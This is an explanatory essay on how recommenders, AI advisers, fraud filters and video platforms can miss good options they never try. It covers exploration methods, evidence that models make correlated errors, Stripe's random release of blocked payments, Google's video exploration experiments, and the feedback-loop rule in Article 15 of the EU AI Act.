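The town's true general appeal is 0.5, so it would suit everyone whose x is above −0.25, or about 62% of people. If the assistant estimates its appeal at −1 from the record, it still recommends the town to the 25% of people whose x is above 0.5. They like it more than the assistant predicted, and their reports can correct the estimate. But if false stories about crime have lowered the estimate to −2.5, the assistant rates the town below the quiet one even for the person who loves bustle most. Nobody moves there, so no new residents' reports correct the estimate.

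Differences between users can therefore correct an error that is small compared with the spread of their tastes, but not a belief that an option is bad for everybody. The proof assumes that such a belief never arises. Without covariate diversity, or with more than two options, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the greedy rule succeeds with some probability.

An assistant also has to notice the differences and adjust its advice. There is some evidence of this in personal finance. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that users can get different advice depending on their gender, financial literacy and familiarity with language models, because their prompts differ. This variation could lead some users to options that others avoid, but it may have little to do with what suits them, and the assistant learns nothing from it unless their results enter the record.

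### How many people follow the advice

A mistaken record would do little harm if people ignored the assistant's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which the UK AI Security Institute tested how often people act on such advice. Most of the 2,302 participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A control group talked with it about hobbies and interests.

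Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The share was 77.7% when the assistant had information about the user and 73.6% when it did not. People did not become more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed even high-stakes advice, as did 62% of those with the most serious problems.

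These figures are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The trial measured whether people did what the assistant suggested, but it did not track the options the assistant advised against. It therefore cannot show how many people gave up a plan because of the conversation, or how those plans would have turned out.

A rate of about 75%, taken at face value, is high but still allows mistakes to be corrected. In the example of the two exercises with an unlucky record of one trial each, suppose 75% of the next 1,000 people follow the record and the other 25% choose at random. About 125 people then try the better exercise. If they all report their results, there is about a 98% chance that its recorded success rate overtakes the other's.

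So the results of people who ignore the assistant can correct its mistaken advice to others, but only if those results reach the record. Someone who never asked for advice, or who rejected it, has no particular reason to tell the assistant what happened. People who ignore a warning may also be, for example, younger or more determined than those who heed it, which would make their results a poor guide for everyone else.

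*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. That reluctance offers little protection against advice based on an unlucky record, because the assistant can give a good justification by truthfully pointing out that the option has had poor results.

### Whether a second assistant would disagree

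People who use different assistants could serve as the separate learners. If one assistant underrated an option and another did not, the second assistant's users would keep trying it. This depends on the assistants making different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one set of results, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. In another set with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

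Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A second good assistant is therefore less likely to catch the first one's mistakes than one might expect from a different company's model. This is no reason to prefer less accurate models, since they make more mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest, and the researchers counted the applicants who got no interview anywhere.

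| How 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants with no interview |
|---|---|
| All use the same model | 75% |
| Each uses a randomly chosen model | About 20% |
| Each ranks at random | About 0.3% |

The first figure follows from the setup, because every firm picks the same quarter of applicants. The second shows that using a variety of models helps a lot but still leaves many people with no chance to prove the models wrong. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so not every exclusion was an avoidance error.

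In a version of the simulation where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted when every firm used the same model, because they got offers from several firms and could choose. But the firms did worse, because the strongest applicants, as judged by people, were less likely to get a job. The firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. These models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

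More recently, Li and Hai (2026) examined wrong rejections separately from wrong approvals in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 models approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. They then estimated how far the models' errors coincide, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means equally accurate models err on exactly the same cases. For pairs of open models from different families, the average was about 0.58 for wrong rejections of good cases and 0.60 for wrong approvals of bad ones.

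When Li and Hai ran the same model several times, the typical figure was about 1. Asking an assistant the same question again therefore provides almost no second opinion.

Their theory shows how much shared errors reduce the benefit of asking many models. If every model is right with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then even an unlimited number of them, deciding by majority, will be wrong this often:

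**Error of a very large majority = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)**

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value, as in the formula for the research loop, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.58, the error is about 13%. A single model would be wrong 20% of the time, so adding more models removes at most about a third of the error. If the models' errors were unrelated, the majority of a large enough group would almost never be wrong.

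Suppose a user asks five such assistants about a good option and gives up on it only if all five advise against it. If the assistants' errors were unrelated, the user would give up on it about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). With a correlation of 0.58, under the same model, this would happen about once in 30 times. That is still much less often than with one assistant (once in five), but about a hundred times as often as with unrelated errors.

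These studies used questions with known answers, while advice about a job or a place to live often can't be checked that way. Errors in such advice may therefore not be correlated to the same degree. Still, learning from much of the same public text could easily lead assistants to share a mistaken low opinion of an option.

### Whether assistants favor doing nothing

An assistant can lead people to avoid options it never warned them against. If it recommends three restaurants in a city that has 3,000, its users may never consider the others. Avoidance errors would be even more common if assistants also tended to discourage people from acting.

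The clearest evidence that language models lean toward inaction comes from moral dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the models with people. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes 22 dilemmas given to both the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When the choice was between following a moral rule and producing the best overall result, the models usually favored inaction, and more strongly than people did. A second study with 490 people found the same.

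It also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", so the wording of a question could change the decision even when the action stayed the same. A model might advise against an action when asked "Should I do it?" but in favor of it when asked "Should I refrain?" According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed both tendencies in more realistic dilemmas, while people showed neither.

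If the tendency to answer "no" carries over to ordinary advice, it would favor avoidance whenever users name the new option in their question, as in "Should I take this job?" Whether it does carry over is uncertain. A model that is reluctant to endorse harming one person to protect others in a moral dilemma may still be willing to recommend a new job. Oh and Demberg (2025) give another reason for doubt. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, they found that merely relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments, and they concluded that earlier findings about such judgments did not hold up.

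Financial advice is a more everyday example. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which AI advice consistently pointed toward safer choices, such as savings accounts and government bonds, although only 20% of users had asked about saving. Responses mentioned keeping money easily available 83% of the time, though only 6% of users had raised the subject. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* adds that the AI tended to let the mix of investments drift instead of recommending trades to restore it.

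This caution may be good for many users. In the Stanford account, most of the simulated people over 30 who followed the advice built meaningful savings, while about 40% of the real people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000. MIT Sloan reports that the advice would bring people closer to the recommendations of standard economic models.

The hot stove effect is also more limited in financial advice than in most other advice, because people who avoid shares can still look up what those shares returned. Someone who turns down a job at a small company can't look up how it would have gone. People could therefore correct overly cautious advice about shares, while similar advice about jobs could last for years.

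### Persuading some users to explore

If self-interested people won't explore enough, the adviser could try to get them to explore more. Banihashem and colleagues trace this idea, called incentivized exploration, to work by Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry (2014) and to later research. The adviser relies on knowing more about past results than users do, not on payment or force.

Suppose a town has two cafés. A visit to the harbor café is worth either 2 points to everyone or 6 points to everyone, with equal chance, so it is worth 4 on average. A visit to the hill café has a 30% chance of being worth 10 points and is otherwise worth nothing, so it is worth 3 on average. The first visitor chooses the harbor café and tells the assistant how it was.

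If the harbor café was worth 2, the next visitor will try the hill café. If it was worth 6, everyone who sees that result will go to the harbor café, and nobody will find out whether the hill café is worth 10.

Now suppose the assistant keeps the result to itself and gives the second visitor a recommendation by the following rule:

- If the harbor café was worth 2, it recommends the hill café.
- If the harbor café was worth 6, it recommends the hill café with a probability of one third and the harbor café otherwise.

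Of every four visitors told "go to the hill café", on average three get this advice because the harbor café was worth 2, and one because it was worth 6. The harbor café would have given these four an average of 3 points ((2 + 2 + 2 + 6) / 4), the same as they can expect from the hill café. A visitor who knows the rule but not the result therefore has no reason to refuse. If the assistant explored slightly less often, she would have a reason to follow its advice.

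When the assistant uses one visitor to explore, that visitor gives up 6 points for an expected 3. But there is a 30% chance that every later visitor gets 10 points instead of 6, an average gain of 1.2 points each. Once three more people have visited, their combined expected gain exceeds the first visitor's expected loss of 3 points.

The method works only because the second visitor cannot see the first one's result, so it could be used by a chat assistant that keeps its evidence private but not by a review site that publishes every rating.

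This secrecy is also the main objection. The assistant knew that the harbor café was worth 6, but it sent a visitor elsewhere to learn something that would benefit others, and she didn't know she was a test subject. A defender could reply that the assistant can publish its rule, and that a person who doesn't know whether she will arrive early or late gains from the rule on average. But accepting a general rule is different from agreeing to a particular experiment, and the visitor who bears the risk gets none of the benefit unless she comes back.

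The defense is reasonable for advice about a cup of coffee, but much weaker for advice about a career or a medical treatment, where one bad trial can do lasting damage. Bastani and colleagues note that giving a patient anything other than the treatment that looks best may be unethical. Firms that explore by approving doubtful payments pay for at least some of their mistakes, but when an adviser explores, the person who trusted it bears the harm.

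An assistant can also explore openly. It could tell users that few people have tried an option and that its poor record may be bad luck, then let those who are curious or have little to lose decide whether to try it. It would probably persuade fewer people this way. Those who volunteered might differ from other users, so the assistant would have to allow for that when it used their results.

Another way to reduce the burden is to experiment only when ordinary use seems not to be producing enough evidence. Bastani and colleagues designed a rule called Greedy-First that always chooses what looks best until a statistical test indicates that it is not learning as fast as it should, and only then starts to explore. In their simulations, it explored less than standard methods and did better. The test also identifies the option that lacks varied enough data, so the people in charge can decide whether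 to look for volunteers to try it or knowingly drop it.

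## Letting through what the model rejects: payments and video recommendations

An adviser has to persuade someone else to try a doubtful option, but a company that makes the decisions itself can explore by accepting some of the cases its model rejects. Payment companies and video platforms have both done this.

### Payments that nobody sees the end of

Stripe processes online payments for millions of businesses, and its fraud system, Radar, gives each payment a risk score. If Radar lets a fraudulent payment through, the cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, which can take two months. If Radar blocks a payment, Stripe doesn't find out whether the buyer was a thief or the card's owner.

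In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, described how this gap damages the next model. In his example, a company trains a fraud model on nine months of payments and blocks every payment that scores above 50. A year later it trains a new model the same way, and the new one is clearly worse. The first model had been blocking the most obvious fraud, so the second had few examples of it to learn from. The company therefore loses evidence about fraudsters as well as about the good customers it refuses. People often guess that fraudsters have changed their methods, but Manapat thinks this cannot explain such a large drop.

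### Forty payments that stand for 800

Manapat's remedy is to let a small random share of the rejected payments proceed. Suppose a model would block 4,000 payments in a month, and the company lets 5% of them (200) through. Two months later, cardholders have disputed 160 of these, and the other 40 have proved legitimate.

Every payment had a 1 in 20 chance of release, so each released payment represents 20 of the 4,000. The company can estimate that about 800 payments were legitimate and 3,200 were fraudulent. With a sample of 200, the true number of legitimate payments is probably between 600 and 1,000.

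The same weighting gives the model's recall, which is the share of all frauds that it identifies. The firm in the hiring study could not calculate recall for its applicants. In another of Manapat's examples, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. The company releases 5,000 of these, or one in 20, and finds 4,000 frauds, which represent 80,000. A further 10,000 frauds score below 50 and go through. The model identifies 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

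When the company trains its next model, it counts each released payment 20 times and every other accepted payment once. The new model learns from roughly the data the company would have if it had blocked nothing. The company knows these weights exactly because it sets the odds of release itself, whereas Li and colleagues had to estimate similar weights from recruiters' past choices.

Letting through the 40 legitimate payments meant also letting through 160 frauds. At $60 each, the frauds led to a loss of $9,600 a month. Manapat suggests thinking of this as a budget, such as $10,000 a month for fraud that the company allows on purpose. He does not say who pays, but Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* tells businesses that they are ultimately responsible for payments they accept, so a shop could lose money on a test unless Stripe made an exception.

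The releases must also be independent of one another. A thief whose card fails may try it ten times, and if each attempt had its own 5% chance of being let through, at least one would succeed 40% of the time. Manapat therefore recommends making one random decision for the whole checkout session.

The sample reveals an avoidance error when the model's estimate is too pessimistic, for example if it put the chance of fraud at 99% when the true chance was 80%. Refusing 800 legitimate payments does not by itself prove such an error. If the model correctly put the chance of fraud at 80%, blocking those payments may be sensible.

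### Sampling near the cut-off

Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the cut-off and very few with the highest scores, because blocking a payment that scores 51 is more likely to be a mistake than blocking one that scores 100. The table applies this to the 4,000 payments, using invented numbers.

| Score | Blocked payments | Legitimate ones among them | Released at a flat 5% | Released at a falling rate |
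|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–60 | 1,500 | 600 | 75 | 150 (10%) |
| 61–80 | 1,500 | 180 | 75 | 45 (3%) |
| 81–100 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 5 (0.5%) |
| Total | 4,000 | 800 | 200 | 200 |

Both methods release 200 payments and estimate the total number of legitimate payments with equal precision. But the falling rate lets through about 135 frauds instead of 160.

The saving leaves the company with less evidence about the highest scores. It would release about one legitimate payment from the top band each month with the flat rate, but only about one every ten months with the falling rate. If the model wrongly gave very high scores to legitimate payments from some small group of customers, the mistake could go uncorrected for years.

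When that rare legitimate payment appears, it counts as 200, although the band contained only 20. Manapat reports that Stripe's early estimates fluctuated for this reason. A payment released with a 1 in 10,000 chance has a weight of 10,000, so the estimates change sharply when it enters or leaves the 90-day period they cover.

A business can also use the sample to see what a different cut-off would do before adopting it. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 60 would admit 600 legitimate payments and 900 frauds. This is profitable if a good customer is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fraud. A business that sells expensive subscriptions might therefore raise the cut-off. But ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* describes a food delivery company for which one fraud can wipe out the profit from nearly 19 good orders, so that company should keep blocking these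 payments.

### Checks that let customers clear themselves

Stripe's later publications give lower error rates. *How we built it*, written around 2023, reports that Radar wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent. At those rates, Radar would wrongly block about 1,000 legitimate payments in a million, roughly the number of attempted frauds. *Optimizing payments at scale*, a newer guide, puts the share of legitimate payments wrongly blocked below 0.05%.

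Any such figure depends on an estimate of how the blocked payments would have turned out. ByteByteGo notes that Stripe has developed its own methods for making this estimate. Stripe does not describe random releases in either publication, so it is unclear whether the company still uses them.

Besides accepting or blocking a risky payment, Stripe can now also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, or request 3DS, in which the card's bank checks the buyer's identity. Stripe treats this choice as a contextual bandit problem and picks the action with the highest expected profit.

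A check like this lets a wrongly suspected customer show that the model was mistaken, at much less risk than letting the payment through unchecked. But according to Stripe, many customers of American banks fail to complete 3DS. An honest buyer who gives up may leave the same record as a thief who can't pass, so some of the model's mistakes may still go undetected.

### Finding an audience for new videos

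A video platform faces a milder version of the problem. It knows little about a new video until people watch it, and a system that recommends whatever looks best will show new videos to few people. A mistaken recommendation wastes a few seconds of a viewer's time rather than losing a shop its goods, as a wrongly approved payment can.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested exploration at Google on a short-video platform with billions of users. An ordinary experiment, comparing users who had an exploring system with everyone else, could have missed the benefit because both groups would have shared the same videos. If exploration had turned an unknown video into a hit, the comparison group would have seen it too.

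The researchers therefore split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only one set containing 5% of the videos, while another 5% of users see only a different set of the same size. All of a creator's videos went to the same group. One group got the usual system, and the other got the same system with some slots reserved for new or little-watched videos.

Extra recommendations would raise a video's numbers even if few people liked it. The researchers therefore stopped giving a video reserved slots after a set number of positive interactions, and counted only the positive interactions that came later. The table shows how many more videos passed each level in the exploring group.

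| Positive interactions after the extra help ended | Period | Increase in the number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The increase was about as large for huge hits as for moderate successes, so the usual system had been missing some very popular videos. The gap between the groups also widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the exploring group making more videos that found an audience. They give percentages without counts, so it is unclear how many videos the increase at 10 million represents.

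### What exploration did for viewers

Su and colleagues write that recommending videos a model is less certain about often reduces how much people use a platform in the short term, and that ordinary experiments often find no benefit or a loss. They do not report how large the loss was for the reserved slots, so we cannot tell from their results when, or whether, that system's benefits made up for it.

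Su and colleagues looked for a long-term benefit indirectly, by making the library smaller. For four weeks, they hid a random share of videos from some users, with a different selection for each user. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and it fell further when they hid more videos. The effect also grew over time. They infer that a larger library of successful videos would make users happier, though they caution that the benefit might level off. Another weakness of the inference is that hiding videos at random removes established favorites, while exploration mostly adds videos that users don't know yet.

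Another experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained one model only on data from an exploring system and another only on data from the usual system. They then ran both models without exploration, so that they could measure the effect of the data separately from the effect of exploring. Over three months, users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploring system's data, and its lead kept growing.

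A gentler form of exploration, which ranked videos by Thompson sampling instead of reserving slots, had no visible downside. In a six-week test, positive interactions with new videos rose by about 1% to 3%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. With the library split, the number of videos that passed 100 or 1,000 positive interactions within a week rose by 5% to 6%. This increase was far smaller than the one with reserved slots, although the two systems ran in separate experiments.

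### Why large operators should explore more

As with large employers, a trial is worth more to a company that can apply the result to more later decisions. A small shop may see only a few more customers like the one it refused, while a payment company may see millions.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each trial costs $50 and that, after n trials, the remaining error in the estimate costs an average of $10/n in each later decision. With N later decisions:

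**Total cost = 50n + 10N / n**

The total is lowest when n = √(N / 5).

| Later decisions | Best number of trials | Trials per 10,000 decisions | Total cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 cents |
| 5 million | 1,000 | 2 | 2 cents |

The larger operator should run ten times as many trials, but those trials should make up a tenth as large a share of its decisions. It also gives up much less per decision to gain the knowledge. The exact numbers depend on how quickly the losses from mistakes shrink as evidence accumulates. The main reason for the difference is that, in general, the precision of an estimate depends mostly on the number of trials and very little on the share of cases tried.

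Larger operators can also notice small effects more easily. Stripe describes minor changes to the messages it sends to banks whose effects any single business would find hard to distinguish from noise. Stripe can measure these effects across its whole network within hours, and some are worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

### Why they may still explore too little

Exploration causes losses before it brings benefits. A fraudulent payment that is let through becomes a loss as soon as the cardholder disputes it, while a better model may take months to recover the money. A video platform that judged exploration by a two-week test of viewing time could easily abandon it before new videos had built an audience. Managers who must meet quarterly targets for fraud or viewing time have a particular reason to abandon it early.

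Some of the benefit also goes to others. A creator who finds an audience on one platform can post the same videos on a rival platform. Shops gain when a payment company learns to recognize good customers, but each shop would prefer the company to run its tests on other shops' sales. The company can overcome this reluctance by spreading the tests across many shops and covering the shops' losses from them, if it expects to keep enough of the benefit.

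Customers whose payments are wrongly declined would gain the most from letting some rejected payments through, but they have little influence on that decision. ByteByteGo cites a survey in which 33% of consumers said they would stop shopping at a business after it wrongly declined their payment once. If they leave without complaining, the business sees only a blocked payment that looks like prevented fraud.

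### Where random acceptance is unacceptable

Random acceptance works for card payments because the losses are limited and a company can refund them. It is unacceptable when a wrong acceptance could kill or seriously injure someone, or when the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. An airport cannot let 5% of suspicious bags onto planes to measure its scanner's accuracy. Irreversible medical decisions raise the same objection.

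A company can reduce the danger by letting through only cases with little at stake, such as charges under $100. But it then learns nothing about its mistakes on larger charges, and honest buyers of expensive goods may differ from honest buyers of cheap ones.

Human review is the natural alternative at the airport, because a guard who opens the bag finds out what is in it. Someone who reviews a blocked payment usually has only the details on a screen to judge by. If the company accepts the payments that reviewers approve, it learns whether those were fraudulent, but not whether the rejected ones were. Reviewers may also be suspicious of the same payments that the model flags. Even so, ByteByteGo explains that sending borderline payments to reviewers instead of blocking them can spare good customers while letting through little extra fraud. This does take up reviewers' time. To find the model's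 confident mistakes as well, a company should give reviewers some randomly chosen payments with very high fraud scores.

Scheduled retrials suit options that may have improved since the company gave up on them. Suppose a shop blocks all orders from a country where 20% were once fraudulent. Every six months, it accepts 50 small orders from that country and reopens sales if no more than two are fraudulent. If the fraud rate has fallen to 1%, the shop will reopen sales about 99% of the time. If the rate is still 20%, it will mistakenly reopen them about once in 800 retrials.

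The retrial must include enough orders to show whether fraud has fallen. With only five orders, the shop would see no fraud a third of the time even at the old rate of 20%. If the country becomes safe just after a retrial, honest customers there must wait nearly six months for the next one. With continuous random sampling, the shop would notice the change sooner, but it would also keep accepting fraudulent orders during the years when the risk hadn't changed.

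### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will soon require some companies to deal with feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Providers must design these systems to prevent biased output from affecting the data they learn from later or, where they cannot, to keep that risk as low as they can. The text, available in the European Commission's *Article 15*, also requires them to address any remaining loops with suitable measures.

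The requirement does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those systems include ones used for employment, education and credit assessment. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into other products.

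A hiring program that keeps learning would therefore fall under the rule. The Act's list of high-risk uses exempts financial fraud detection and does not include recommending entertainment videos, so the systems at Stripe and Google would generally not count as high-risk.

It is less clear whether Article 15 covers options that a system never tries. Suppose a hiring program rejects all theater graduates and so gets no new results about them. The rejections affect the program's future data by keeping those results out, so a natural reading of the article would cover them. But a provider might argue that the rejections are not biased, since the program's records seem to support them, and only the missing results could show whether that is right. The article does not require providers to accept any of the cases their systems would reject, or to estimate how many of those cases are good.

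The rule on feedback loops also applies only to systems that continue to learn. A fixed model could reject the same good applicants for years without breaching it, although the Act's other requirements on accuracy and training data would still apply. The wording leaves unclear whether the rule applies when a provider replaces a fixed model every year with one trained on the previous model's decisions.

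The Act relies on monitoring after release to catch problems that emerge as a system learns. Under a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also report serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. A wrongful rejection could violate someone's rights if it involved illegal discrimination. But an applicant who would have done the job well usually can't prove it, so the provider has no incident to report.
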